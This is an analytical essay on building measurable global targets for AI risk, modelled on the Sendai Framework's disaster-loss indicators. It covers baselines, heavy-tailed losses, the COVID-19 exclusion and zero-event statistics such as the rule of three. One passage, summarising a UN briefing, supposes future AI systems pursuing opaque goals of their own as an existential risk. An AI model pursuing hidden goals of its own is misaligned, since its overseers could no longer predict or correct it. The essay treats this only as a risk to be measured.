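# Measurable Global Targets for Reducing AI Risk: Lessons from Disaster Loss Indicators

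## What the Sendai Framework measures and why AI is a harder case

The Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction 2015–2030 is a United Nations agreement on reducing the deaths, damage and disruption that disasters cause. UN member states adopted it in Sendai, Japan, in March 2015. It contains seven global targets, lettered A to G. Countries report their progress through 38 indicators, which an intergovernmental working group drew up and the General Assembly endorsed in February 2017. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR, formerly UNISDR) compiles the results.

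An indicator is a quantity that someone measures repeatedly by a fixed rule to show how something is changing. A target is the value governments want the indicator to reach, or the direction they want it to move, by a stated date. A baseline is the earlier value or period they use to judge progress. For a town on a river, the indicator might be flood deaths per year, with the 2005–2015 average as the baseline and a lower average by 2030 as the target. Flood deaths are a lagging indicator, which measures harm that has already happened. A leading indicator measures conditions thought to precede harm, such as the number of weak sections that engineers find in the town's levee.

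### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Disaster specialists also split risk itself into parts. PreventionWeb's *Disaster risk*, an explainer on a website that UNDRR runs, presents it as a product:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

The hazard is the source of possible harm, exposure is what lies in its way, and vulnerability is how easily the exposed people and things are harmed. In the river town, the hazard is the flood, including its depth and frequency, and the exposure is the people and buildings on the flood plain. Their vulnerability is how badly they fare when the flood comes. A family with two hours' warning, for example, is less vulnerable than one asleep in a mud-brick house. A dam upstream lowers the risk by reducing the hazard, a ban on building near the river by reducing exposure, and a siren by reducing vulnerability.

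In an AI example, the hazard is a model's ability to find and exploit software flaws with little human help, in the hands of anyone willing to use it for an attack. The exposure is the hospitals whose systems attackers can reach over the internet. Their vulnerability comes from unpatched software, missing backups and staff who have never practised working on paper. The model's score on a test of hacking skill would be a leading indicator, and days of hospital care lost to attacks would be a lagging one.

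The equation has appeared in AI safety writing since at least 2022. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) includes it with the caution that the multiplication sign "merely indicates interaction", so multiplying three scores would not give a probability. The paper also includes a longer version that divides the product by a society's ability to cope.

The vocabulary of disaster risk does not transfer perfectly to AI. *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C²AIRA)* (2023), a review of frameworks for assessing AI risk, defines exposure as people and property "located within zones affected by AI-related hazards". That wording comes from flood maps, and it is hard to say where the zone of a piece of software ends. The review also places vulnerability in the AI system, whereas disaster specialists place it in the people and assets that suffer the harm. The disaster usage is better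 for setting targets because it distinguishes a hospital's missing backups from a model's missing safeguards, which different people have to fix.

### The seven targets

UNDRR's *Indicators and their linkages to the SDGs* lists the targets and all 38 indicators. (The SDGs are the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which reuse several of the same figures.)

| Target | Agreed aim | By | Indicators | What countries count |
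|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Substantially reduce" disaster mortality | 2030 | 3 | Deaths and missing persons |
| B | "Substantially reduce" the number of people affected | 2030 | 5 | People injured or ill, or with homes or livelihoods damaged or destroyed |
| C | "Reduce" direct economic loss relative to global GDP | 2030 | 6 | Losses in farming, other productive assets, housing, infrastructure and cultural heritage |
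| D | "Substantially reduce" damage to critical infrastructure and disruption of basic services | 2030 | 8 | Damaged facilities; interruptions to schooling, health care and other services |
| E | "Substantially increase" the number of countries with risk reduction strategies | 2020 | 2 | Countries, and the share of local governments, with a strategy |
| F | "Substantially enhance" cooperation to developing countries | 2030 | 8 | Official funding, programmes and countries supported |
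| G | "Substantially increase" access to early warning and risk information | 2030 | 6 | Warning systems, people covered, local plans, evacuations |

Six of the 38 are compound indicators, which countries or UNDRR calculate from others. The simplest is A-1, the headline figure for Target A:

A-1 = (deaths + missing persons) ÷ population × 100,000

Suppose a country of 20 million people records 150 disaster deaths and 50 people missing in a year. Dividing the total of 200 by 20 million and multiplying by 100,000 gives an A-1 of 1.0. The global target compares the world's average rate in 2020–2030 with its average in 2005–2015.

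UNISDR's *Indicator 13.1.1* (2018), the official description of a related SDG indicator, limits deaths to people who died during the disaster or directly after it, as a direct result of the event. A missing person is someone whose whereabouts have been unknown since the event. This includes people presumed dead without a body, if an official report has been filed. The SDG indicator also adds everyone "directly affected" to the same sum, so one evacuee counts as much as one death, whereas A-1 excludes evacuees.

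UN-Habitat's *Metadata on SDG Indicator 11.5.1* (2020) explains that dividing by population is useful because a growing population may put more people in the path of hazards, which alone would raise a raw count. But the division also means that A-1 can fall when the number of people lost does not. If the country above grew to 25 million and again lost 200 people, its A-1 would fall to 0.8.

Targets A to D measure losses, so their indicators are lagging. Targets E to G measure action, meaning what governments have adopted, funded or built. A country can score well on E by adopting and implementing a strategy even if the strategy doesn't work, and F covers money and programmes but not whether they made anyone safer. Only G-6, the share of at-risk people protected by timely evacuation, comes close to linking an action to its result. The action targets rest on the assumption that strategies,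 money and warnings lead to fewer deaths. For floods and cyclones, countries can check that assumption against the loss targets.

The targets are worded more loosely than the measurement system around them. States attached no percentage to any of the seven. Targets A and B, on deaths and people affected, are the most testable because each names two periods to compare. But an average one per cent below the baseline would satisfy the phrase "aiming to lower", and neither target defines how much "substantially" requires. Target C omits the word "substantially". This is partly encouraging for AI, because governments agreed on global targets without agreeing on numbers. For deaths and people affected, though, they still needed a past decade to compare with.

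### Whether AI falls within the framework

None of the 38 indicators mentions AI. The argument for including it starts with the framework's scope. According to UNDRR, the framework covers disasters "caused by natural or man-made hazards" and related technological hazards, whether frequent or infrequent, sudden or slow. The General Assembly defines a hazard just as broadly, as a "process, phenomenon or human activity" that may cause death, damage or disruption. It is hard to read that definition as excluding AI.

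*Existential risk and rapid technological change* (2023), a UNDRR thematic study for the midterm review of the Sendai Framework, covers biotechnology and AI. It explicitly places both existential risk and technological hazards within the framework's scope. The study carries weight as the position of the UN's disaster office, but it did not add an AI indicator to the list that states endorsed.

Even on a generous reading, the Sendai Framework probably excludes harm that AI causes by contributing to armed conflict. In guidance to health ministries on Sendai reporting, the World Health Organization (WHO) (2020) noted that the framework does not directly address societal hazards, which in UNDRR's classification include armed conflict. Deaths in a war that an AI system helped to start would therefore not normally count toward A-1.

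A second UN publication of the same year examined in more detail how AI could cause a disaster. In *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, a briefing from UNDRR, the International Science Council and two research groups, Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) studied which known hazards could grow into global catastrophes. Starting from a list of 302 hazards compiled by UNDRR and the Science Council, they surveyed specialists from expert groups linked to UNDRR. From 254 responses they identified ten hazards, including deadly pandemics, nuclear weapons and infrastructure disruption. Respondents also named climate change and AI, two drivers that were not on the list.

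The briefing describes AI as a "transformative process" because it can create, modify or amplify other hazards, as well as exposures and vulnerabilities. Misuse of AI in biotechnology could produce deadlier pathogens. AI-driven decisions could accidentally escalate a geopolitical crisis, or leave undetected an outbreak that people would otherwise have contained. AI can therefore alter all three factors in the risk equation at once, and it can do so in disasters that are classified under other hazards. The briefing also treats AI as a possible existential risk in its own right, through future systems that pursue opaque goals of their own.

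The survey behind this is modest evidence because it collected opinions about what could escalate without estimating how likely that is. Some judgments also came from few people, such as the unanimous one on international armed conflict, which came from 26 respondents. The account of AI as an amplifier depends less on the survey than on the mechanisms the paper describes, which are plausible enough to take seriously when designing an indicator.

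Stauffer and colleagues suggested that their work could inform the next revision of the hazard list. That revision came out in 2025 and still does not include AI. PreventionWeb's *2025 Hazard Information Profiles (HIPs) online reference* (2025) has 281 entries, from avalanche to suicide cluster. The closest to AI are seven cyber hazards, including malware, supply chain attack and phishing.

The most likely reason is the criteria for including a hazard. According to UNDRR and International Science Council's *Update of the UNDRR-ISC Hazard Information Profiles* (2025), the original working group included a hazard only if it could affect a community, had "measurable spatial and temporal components", and was something people could take measures against. The group excluded underlying drivers of risk, such as climate change, and complex human activities that cannot be reduced to one or a few hazards.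 AI, as the 2023 briefing describes it, fits both exclusions. It could still be added, since the new numbering system leaves room for additions and the report recommends that future reviews look for emerging hazards.

The omission matters in practice because UNDRR uses this list to standardise hazard names in its online system for Sendai reporting. If malware written by an AI model cut off a city's power, the obvious entries would be "Malware" or "Power Outage". The deaths would count towards A-1, but someone reading the data later could not tell that AI was involved.

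### What makes AI harder to measure

Even if governments settled the question of scope and wanted an AI counterpart to Target A, they would have no past catastrophe to use as a baseline. The hazard would also change from year to year, and people would dispute which deaths AI had caused.

Although AI catastrophe has no record, there are plenty of cases of everyday AI harm. ASIS International's *2026 international safety report*, a trade-press account of that year's International AI Safety Report, describes fraudsters' growing use of deepfakes (realistic AI-generated images, video or audio), with tools that are often free and need no expertise. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor that sorts news stories about AI by whether a system has directly or indirectly caused harm or could plausibly do so. One entry, OECD's *AI Predicted to Drive Sophisticated Cybersecurity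 Threats by 2026* (2025), applies this distinction to a story about a company's forecast of AI-driven attacks, noting that the story reported no specific incident.

Disaster specialists make a similar division between extensive risk, from frequent events with low impact, and intensive risk, from rare events with high impact. They have records of both kinds. Great earthquakes are rare, for example, but seismologists have measured many of them. There are no recorded AI events of the intensive kind.

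How empty the record of global catastrophes is depends on the threshold. Stauffer and colleagues use a common one, the loss of at least 10 per cent of the world's population, but concede that the figure is arbitrary. They put the toll of COVID-19 at around 0.1 per cent. If a catastrophe at the 10 per cent threshold caused all its deaths in one year, A-1 would be 10,000 per 100,000 people. An AI version of the indicator would have been close to zero in every earlier year, so governments could not have substantially reduced it. Everyday harm is a poor substitute measure because deepfake fraud and an engineered pandemic have little in common beyond the technology, and a fall in one is weak evidence about the other.

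The second problem is how fast AI changes. PreventionWeb describes risk assessment as starting with historical events and then allowing for change, and it warns that disaster risk can also shift quickly. An engineer can still learn a good deal about next year's floods from a river's last fifty years, even though climate change has made old flood records less reliable. In 2023, Stauffer and colleagues named OpenAI's ChatGPT, DeepMind's Gato and Microsoft's Bing Chat as powerful systems, and their immediate worries about them were bias, false information and undue influence on vulnerable users. By June 2026, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States was warning that advanced models could soon enable catastrophic cyberattacks on governments and businesses, according to OECD's *Five Eyes Agencies Warn of Imminent AI-Driven Cybersecurity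 Threats* (2026). A baseline of ten or eleven years, like Target A's, would average across systems that barely resemble one another.

Attribution may be the hardest of the three to solve, because it would remain a problem even after a catastrophe. Sendai reporting already handles some difficult cases, such as outbreaks and heatwaves. Under WHO guidance, an outbreak counts as an event once cases exceed an expected level, each death must meet the case definition for the disease, and the count stops when authorities declare the outbreak over. For a heatwave, officials can count deaths directly related to heat or estimate excess mortality, the number of deaths above what is normal for the period. These methods work because a disease can be diagnosed and a hot week can be compared with ordinary weeks. Harm from AI has no equivalent diagnosis, and once hospitals, banks and laboratories all use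 AI, there is no unaffected period left for comparison.

AI is a harder case partly because researchers have seldom spelled out the steps between an AI system and a mass-casualty event. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) identifies this gap and maps pathways from hazard to harm for six catastrophic risks. These maps help in choosing what to monitor because they show where AI could enter the chain, but they don't show how much of the outcome to attribute to AI. For example, if an engineered virus caused an outbreak and its makers had consulted a chatbot at two of ten steps, WHO's rules would yield a death toll. One careful statistician might then attribute all the deaths to AI, reasoning that the makers would have failed without help, while another might attribute none, reasoning that a textbook would have served them as well.

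## How a loss target is built and what distorts it

Officials have to settle many questions like the one about the chatbot before they can calculate a figure such as A-1. They decide which events count as disasters and which deaths to attribute to each. They add up what governments report, divide by population or GDP, and compare the result with an earlier period. Any of these choices can shift the final figure, sometimes by more than a real change in safety would.

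### From an event to a rate

Shortly before states adopted the Sendai Framework, the epidemiologist Debarati Guha-Sapir argued in *Monitoring Sustainable Development Goals* (2015) that monitoring needs a measurable definition of a "disastrous event", because otherwise the count depends on whoever decides at the time. EM-DAT, the database run by her Centre for Research on the Epidemiology of Disasters (CRED) in Brussels, uses thresholds such as ten deaths or 100 people affected. The Sendai Framework also covers small disasters, so a landslide that kills three people counts towards A-1 but would normally fall below EM-DAT's thresholds.

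Governments enter their figures in the Sendai Framework Monitor, an online reporting system. UNDRR describes the data as "country-owned" and "government validated", which means countries largely report on themselves.

UNDRR then divides deaths by population and economic losses by GDP. Dividing by GDP greatly changes how large losses look. North America had $69.57 billion of direct losses in 2023, but only 0.23 per cent of its GDP (UNDRR, 2025). The least developed countries accounted for 12.91 per cent of the losses reported for 2015–2024 but only 1.36 per cent of GDP. Losses averaged 0.28 per cent of GDP overall, so theirs come to about 2.7 per cent of their GDP.

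The last step is to compare two periods. Target A officially compares 2020–2030 with 2005–2015, but UN publications compare a moving ten-year window with a 2005–2014 baseline. All results so far are therefore interim. The latest window, 2016–2025, includes only six years of the official 2020–2030 period.

### The percentages that negotiators left out

Five months before the Sendai conference, Mitchell, Guha-Sapir and colleagues (2014) proposed numerical targets in *Setting, measuring and monitoring targets for reducing disaster risk*, written for the Overseas Development Institute (ODI), a London think tank. They suggested halving disaster deaths by 2030, relative to the population exposed, and cutting economic losses by 20 per cent relative to GDP.

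Neither number came from a formula. Mitchell and colleagues extended the trend in EM-DAT records for 1980–2013 and projected that mortality would fall from 14.3 deaths per million people in 1980 to 8.1 in 2030. That is a 43 per cent fall over fifty years, much slower than halving in fifteen years.

Some countries have reduced disaster deaths quickly. Japan passed a disaster law in 1961, and its annual typhoon deaths fell from 1.1 per 100,000 people in the 1950s to 0.08 in the 1960s, although the 1950s had also been unusually stormy. In Chile, an earthquake in 1906 killed 3,886 people when Valparaíso had 160,000 residents, while a stronger one in 2010 killed 525 when Concepción had 945,000. Relative to the city's population, the death toll in 2010 was about one-fortieth of that in 1906.

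The economic target was more modest because building codes are designed to save lives rather than property. There was also less evidence for it, since only 36 per cent of the events in the database had any figure for economic loss.

Mitchell and colleagues called setting such targets "as much an art as it is a science". They warned that observed losses could give a false impression of success if countries were simply lucky, and recommended modelled risk as the baseline instead. A negotiating draft from August 2014 left the percentages blank. The text that states adopted used "substantially" instead of percentages for deaths and people affected.

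### Results for Targets A to D

UNDRR's *Sendai Framework Monitor data and analytics* gives the most recent results, as of April 2026. The figures for Targets A and B exclude COVID-19.

| Target | 2005–2014 | 2016–2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: dead and missing per 100,000 people, yearly average | 2.12 | 0.75 | Down 65% |
| B: people affected per 100,000, yearly average | 1,227 | 2,449 | Up 100% |
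| C: direct economic loss | Not given | Over $1 trillion; more than 0.3% of reporting countries' GDP | Not given |
| D: damaged facilities and disrupted services | Not given | 92,947 facilities; over 1.6 million disruptions | Not given |

The doubling under Target B can be consistent with the fall under Target A, because a family that evacuates in time but loses its home is counted under Target B instead of Target A. The UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026) attributes the divergence to better life-saving measures and to growing exposure and vulnerability. More complete reporting would also raise the count. The published averages differ too. The Statistics Division gives 123 million people affected a year for 2015–2024, while UNDRR gives 100 million for 2016–2025. Nine of the ten years are the same and the two rates are almost identical,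 so the different dates cannot easily explain the gap.

The figures for Targets C and D cannot show progress without a baseline. The Target D figures are almost certainly annual averages, although UNDRR's wording makes them look like ten-year totals. The same page puts damage in the least developed countries alone at 37,493 facilities a year, and the United Nations' *Implementation of the Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction 2015–2030* (2024) gave an annual average of 94,428 for all reporting countries in 2015–2023. For Target C, a trillion dollars over a decade is about $100 billion a year. UNDRR's *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2025* (2025) puts direct costs at $180–200 billion a year for 2001–2020, so national reports may be missing close to half the losses.

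The mortality baseline has also changed, even though the decade it describes ended in 2014.

| Source | Baseline, 2005–2014 | Later rate | Later period | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNDRR, April 2021 | 1.98 | 1.32 | 2011–2020 | 33% |
| United Nations, 2024 | 1.62 | 0.82 | 2014–2023 | 49% |
| UN Statistics Division, 2026 | 2.11 | 0.75 | 2015–2024 | 64% |
| UNDRR, April 2026 | 2.12 | 0.75 | 2016–2025 | 65% |

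The most likely explanation is that countries have added or corrected old records. If the baseline had stayed at 1.62, the latest fall would be 54 per cent instead of 65.

The population used to calculate the rate has also changed. The Statistics Division reports average deaths of 88,185 a year for 2005–2014 and 41,023 for 2015–2024. Dividing these by the published rates implies populations of about 4.2 billion and 5.5 billion, a rise of 31 per cent. World population grew by only about 12 per cent, so the later figure presumably covers more countries. Deaths fell by 53 per cent, which would have lowered the rate by a little under 60 per cent if the population covered had grown only as fast as the world's. But the deaths in the later figure include those in the added countries, so a fixed group of countries might show a larger or a smaller fall.

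### What four disasters do to the average

Disaster losses are heavy-tailed, meaning a few extreme events make up most of the total. *Predicting hazards of climate extremes* (Pacifici, Padoan and Mysiak, 2025) examined 4,055 records of floods, storms and extreme temperatures in the European Union from 1980 to 2023. The costliest 5 per cent accounted for 64 per cent of economic losses, and the bottom 75 per cent for 7 per cent. Deaths followed a similar pattern.

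Guha-Sapir warned that a single major earthquake can completely change a ten-year baseline. She noted that a country's apparent performance could depend on whether the earthquake struck during 2005–2014 or a year before or after. The Indian Ocean tsunami killed about 227,000 people on 26 December 2004, six days before the baseline decade began. Starting the decade a year earlier would have raised average deaths by roughly a quarter and made later progress look even better.

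A rough calculation shows how much of the reported fall depends on such events. It removes the four deadliest sudden disasters from each decade, leaving aside heatwaves and droughts, whose tolls are mostly statistical estimates. For 2005–2014 these are:

- the 2010 Haiti earthquake (222,570 deaths, the estimate that Mitchell and colleagues use)
- Cyclone Nargis in Myanmar in 2008 (about 138,000)
- the 2008 Sichuan earthquake in China (about 87,000)
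- the 2005 Kashmir earthquake (about 73,000)

For 2015–2024 they are:

- the 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye and Syria (about 56,000)
- the 2023 floods in Libya (about 12,000, though estimates vary widely)
- the 2015 Nepal earthquake (about 9,000)
- the 2018 earthquake and tsunami in Sulawesi, Indonesia (about 4,300)

Apart from Haiti's, these are rounded versions of widely cited tolls, some of which include missing people.

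| | 2005–2014 | 2015–2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average deaths a year, as reported | 88,185 | 41,023 | Down 53% |
| Deaths in the four disasters | about 521,000 | about 81,000 | |
| Average deaths a year without them | about 36,100 | about 32,900 | Down 9% |

Excluding eight disasters from the twenty years removes most of the fall. Mortality per 100,000, calculated from the populations implied by the published rates, would still drop by about 30 per cent, well short of the halving ODI proposed.

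The calculation assumes that governments entered all eight disasters in the Monitor, but a global average doesn't show whether they did. If Haiti's earthquake were missing, for example, removing the other three from the baseline would leave about 58,400 deaths a year, and the fall would be 44 per cent. The revision of the baseline from 1.62 to 2.12 is equivalent to about 209,000 deaths over the decade on the current population base, which could be the result of one country adding one disaster of Haiti's size.

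EM-DAT, a separate dataset, offers a partial check. According to AFP's *Climate change fuels disasters but deaths don't add up*, it has 36,652 storm deaths for 2015–2025, down 80 per cent from 184,237 in the previous decade. Excluding Cyclone Nargis from the earlier total reduces the fall to about 20 per cent. Flood deaths fell by 16 per cent. These figures are consistent with a real improvement that is much smaller than the headline figure.

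A serious objection to leaving out the extremes is that preventing them is a large part of the purpose of disaster policy. If an evacuation keeps a cyclone's death toll at 1,000 instead of 100,000, that cyclone never appears on the list of deadliest events, and a calculation that excludes the listed events does not show the deaths avoided. The figure without extremes is best used to test how much the headline figure depends on them.

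In its annual report for 2025, UNDRR says its work made the fall in mortality possible, but the trend cannot establish that. A comparison in the same report is more useful. Countries with comprehensive early warning systems have one-sixth the disaster mortality of others, though warnings may not explain the whole difference, because richer countries probably have both better warnings and stronger buildings. Luck also helped in the latest period, since 2025 had no "mega-disaster", according to a review summarised by South Africa Today.

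### The COVID-19 exclusion

Targets A and B leave out the COVID-19 pandemic, which was the worst disaster in over 70 years according to the *World Disasters Report 2022* (2023) by the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC). By October 2022 it had caused 6.5 million confirmed deaths. Averaged over 2015–2024, that is 650,000 deaths a year, compared with about 41,000 a year from all other reported disasters.

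In a world of 8 billion people, those deaths add about 8.1 per 100,000 to the reported rate of 0.75. The total of about 8.9 is more than four times the baseline, whereas the reported rate is almost two-thirds below it. The rate would also exceed the baseline over the official comparison period, 2020–2030, because confirmed COVID-19 deaths alone would average 7.4 per 100,000 a year.

The UN used to count COVID-19 deaths as disaster deaths. *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2022* (UN Statistics Division, 2022) gives 297,540 disaster deaths for 2020, as reported by 80 countries, and a preliminary analysis attributed at least 80 per cent of them to COVID-19. The report concluded that the pandemic had put the mortality goal "beyond reach". Adding only those COVID-19 deaths, about 238,000, to the 2015–2024 total would reduce the decline in average deaths from 53 to 26 per cent.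 They were about an eighth of the 1.9 million COVID-19 deaths that WHO had compiled by the end of 2020.

There are good reasons for a figure that excludes the pandemic. The baseline decade had nothing on the same scale. With COVID-19 included, a government could not tell from the global rate whether flood warnings or stronger buildings were saving lives. The COVID-19 death count is also very uncertain. IFRC gives an official toll of just over 1.8 million for 2020 and an estimate of 3 million that allows for unreported cases. The gap between the two is larger than all the disaster deaths in the baseline decade.

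The case against excluding COVID-19 deaths is stronger when the figure is used to judge whether Target A is being met. The Sendai Framework covers biological hazards, and the target makes no exception for large ones. The exclusion is also one-sided, because the Haiti earthquake stays in the baseline while COVID-19, a far larger disaster, is removed from the later period. The UN had already published results that included COVID-19, so the effect on the trend was already known when the change was made. UNDRR labels the exclusion clearly, but it would do better to publish the rates with and without COVID-19 side by side.

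### Missing reports and disputed deaths

The number of countries using the Monitor rose from 116, when United Nations (2019) described Target A as "on track", to 176 by October 2025, but only 87 of those had reported on all seven targets. A country that sends no mortality data is left out of both the death count and the population total, so the global rate is understated if disasters there are unusually deadly.

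Sometimes gaps in the data make it impossible to assess a target. The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) set a regional target of cutting disaster mortality by at least 10 per cent from its 2019 level by 2025. PAHO's *Mortality rate due to disasters per 100 000 population* rates the target "Not enough data".

Even complete reporting would not settle which deaths to count. After Hurricane Ike in 2008, ordinary death records in Texas showed four hurricane deaths, while a surveillance system set up to track them found 74. In Puerto Rico, officials first attributed 16 deaths to Hurricane Maria in 2017 and later raised the figure to 64, but Santos-Lozada and Howard estimated more than 1,000 excess deaths. Haiti's official toll for the 2010 earthquake was 316,000, whereas Kolbe and colleagues estimated 158,679. Using the lower Haiti figure reduces the global baseline by almost 16,000 deaths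 a year.

The UN focuses on direct, short-term deaths, which are easier to attribute to a disaster, but its guidance lets each country decide which causes of death to include and when to stop counting. That is reasonable for tracking one country over time, as long as that country keeps the same rules. But a global total mixes different definitions, and a government that shortens its cut-off can report fewer deaths even if just as many people die.

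A narrow definition undercounts losses from slow disasters most. The Lancet Countdown, a research project on climate and health, estimated 546,000 heat-related deaths a year in 2012–2021, according to AFP. That is about thirteen times the Monitor's average annual death toll for all disasters in 2015–2024. The two figures measure different things, but a country that switched from counting only direct heat deaths to using broader estimates could erase years of reported progress.

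Guha-Sapir proposed that officials avoid the argument over direct and indirect deaths by measuring excess mortality in the affected community for a period such as six months after the disaster. The baseline would be ordinary mortality instead of a decade of past disasters, so an earthquake in another year could not distort it. The count would also include deaths caused by closed clinics or a lack of clean water.

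Its weakness is that it needs data that is often missing. Around 60 per cent of deaths worldwide go unregistered, according to estimates from the mid-2010s, though quick household surveys can fill some of the gap. It also doesn't stop one huge disaster from dominating a global total.

In March 2026 the UN endorsed its first global framework for disaster statistics, according to Scoop's *UN Endorses First-Ever Global Statistical Framework To Measure Disaster Risk And Impacts*. Its common rules may make future figures more comparable, but they cannot fill in deaths that nobody recorded in 2005–2014.

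### What this implies for AI

Governments would need to write the rules for an AI loss target before counting began. The most important rule would define how much an AI system must have contributed to a death or financial loss for it to count. Governments would also need to compare losses across a fixed group of reporting countries, because the number of reports would probably grow quickly in the early years and make harm appear to rise.

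Choosing a denominator would be harder for AI than for disasters, because AI use can multiply within a few years while population changes slowly. Deaths per 100,000 people could rise while deaths per million uses fell, so companies and their critics could cite different figures. The rate per person is the better headline figure for a public safety target because it measures the harm people suffer.

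Guha-Sapir's method could help in a few cases. If a faulty AI system shut down a group of hospitals for a week, officials could compare deaths that week with deaths in a normal one. The comparison would work because the failure was sudden and local, but it would be much less useful for a gradual harm, such as slightly worse diagnoses across a whole health service.

The heavy tail is the most serious problem. Suppose that AI-related accidents killed 500 people a year in one decade and 400 a year in the next, but the second decade also included an attack that killed 50,000. Average deaths would rise from 500 to 5,400 a year, and officials would be tempted to exclude the attack, as with COVID-19. They should decide in advance to publish the average with and without the largest event, and to judge the target on the complete figure.

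A loss target works best for frequent harms such as fraud or service outages, where a year's total does not depend on one event. A target for catastrophic losses would be met every year until a catastrophe happened.

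## What a record without catastrophes can show

A run of years without an AI catastrophe would be stronger evidence that government policies worked the longer it lasted and the more often people had expected catastrophes. Governments would be tempted to treat a long run as proof. Doctors use a simple formula for the same problem when they judge the risk of a complication that none of their patients has had yet.

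### The rule of three

Suppose that catastrophes happen at random, at a constant average rate of λ a year. The chance of a clean record, meaning no catastrophe in n years, is then:

P(no events in n years) = e^(−λn)

The higher the rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which a record this clean would have only a 5 per cent chance. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for λ gives:

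λ = −ln(0.05) ÷ n = 2.996 ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how common an event could be when none has been observed. If no event occurs in n years, the upper bound on the annual rate is about 3 ÷ n, at 95 per cent confidence. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so widely used chatbots are about four years old. If nothing in those four years counts as an AI catastrophe, the upper bound is 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75 a year. This limit is very weak, since it allows three catastrophes every four years. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent a year would take about 300 years without a catastrophe, and a limit of 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000.

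*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who read reports of operations with no complications. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives a standard example about dyes that radiologists inject before a scan. An old dye causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one has caused none in 167. The upper bound on the new dye's risk is 3 ÷ 167, or 1.8 per cent, which is twelve times the known risk of the old one. Doctors would need about 2,000 patients without a reaction to show that the new dye was at least as safe.

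A hospital can find 2,000 patients in a few years. AI companies can point to billions of conversations without a disaster, but counting conversations instead of years does not lower the upper bound on the yearly rate. If a billion chatbot conversations have led to no catastrophe, the upper bound is three catastrophes per billion conversations. At ten billion conversations a year, that allows 30 catastrophes a year. The rule gives the same bound for a tenth of a year without a catastrophe, which is how long a billion conversations take at that pace.

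### Judging a target by one decade

Suppose the true rate is one catastrophe per decade, and governments set a target of none in the next ten years. If they don't reduce the risk, they still have a 37 per cent chance, or e^(−1), of meeting the target. If the risk changes, the chance is e^(−n), where n is the new expected number of catastrophes in those ten years.

| What happens to the risk | Catastrophes a year | Chance of a clean decade |
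|---|---|---|
| It doubles | 0.2 | 14% |
| It stays the same | 0.1 | 37% |
| It halves | 0.05 | 61% |
| It falls by 90% | 0.01 | 90% |

Governments that halved the risk would miss the target of a clean decade 39 per cent of the time, while governments that did nothing would meet it 37 per cent of the time. Even eliminating the risk would be hard to recognise, because a clean decade would then be certain, but only 2.7 times as likely as with no improvement. If the risk were one catastrophe per century, a clean decade would have a 90 per cent chance without any improvement, so governments could learn almost nothing from it.

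A baseline decade like the one used for disaster deaths would not solve this. If the rate stayed at one catastrophe per decade, the second decade would have fewer than the first about 35 per cent of the time, and more just as often.

### How prior beliefs determine the answer

The rule of three ignores everything people know apart from the clean record. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what someone believes about the rate beforehand, and updates it with the record. For a yearly rate, the most convenient prior is the gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to:

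λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ)

The numbers a and b describe the belief. It has the same weight as having already seen a events in b years, so the expected rate is a ÷ b. To update the prior after n clean years, the analyst multiplies it by e^(−λn), the chance of such a record. The result is another gamma distribution, with b + n in place of b:

Expected rate after n clean years = a ÷ (b + n)

Here are four imaginary analysts, with their expected rates given as catastrophes per century.

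| Analyst | a | b | Before | After 4 clean years | After 100 clean years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Pessimist | 1 | 10 | 10 | 7.1 | 0.9 |
| Unsure pessimist | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Confident pessimist | 10 | 100 | 10 | 9.6 | 5.0 |

The optimist's and the pessimist's initial estimates of the catastrophe rate differ by a factor of 100. After four years without a catastrophe, they still differ by a factor of about 70, and after a century without one, by a factor of ten. The three pessimists start with the same expected rate but differ in how confident they are in it. After the same four years, the unsure pessimist expects about a fifth as many catastrophes as the confident one.

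Several priors are designed to be neutral by containing as little information as possible, but they give very different upper bounds when there are no events. With b set to zero and four clean years, a = 1 gives an upper bound of 0.75 a year, a = 0.5 gives 0.48, and the bound approaches zero as a does. Winkler and colleagues found the same pattern for the new dye, using a related family of distributions suited to proportions. They concluded that analysts should state a prior that honestly reflects what they know. Centring the prior on the old dye's risk lowered the upper bound for the new dye from 1.8 per cent to 0.11 per cent.

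They also warned against using the upper bound as a cautious estimate. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Using the rule of three to estimate the test's false-positive rate put her chance of having the disorder at under 2 per cent, while a prior based on what was known about the test put it at about 5 per cent. The cautious estimate of false positives had made it seem less likely that she was ill. Upper bounds can also make a risk look too high. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that pessimism compounds when analysts combine several upper bounds, as a regulator might when multiplying the chances of each step towards an AI disaster.

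People disagree about the right prior for how often AI will cause a catastrophe. Four years without a catastrophe is too short a record to settle a disagreement between someone who expects one every decade and someone who expects one every thousand years.

### When the hazard grows

All of these calculations assume a constant rate, which is generous for a technology that changes as quickly as AI. Suppose instead that the rate doubles every year. Last year then had half of this year's risk, the year before had a quarter, and so on. A clean record, however long, counts for this many years at today's rate:

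1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … < 2

Three divided by two is 1.5, so a record without catastrophes, however long, cannot lower the upper bound on today's rate below 1.5 catastrophes a year. Four years without a catastrophe already lower the bound to 1.6, so waiting longer barely lowers it further, and by next year the rate will have doubled again.

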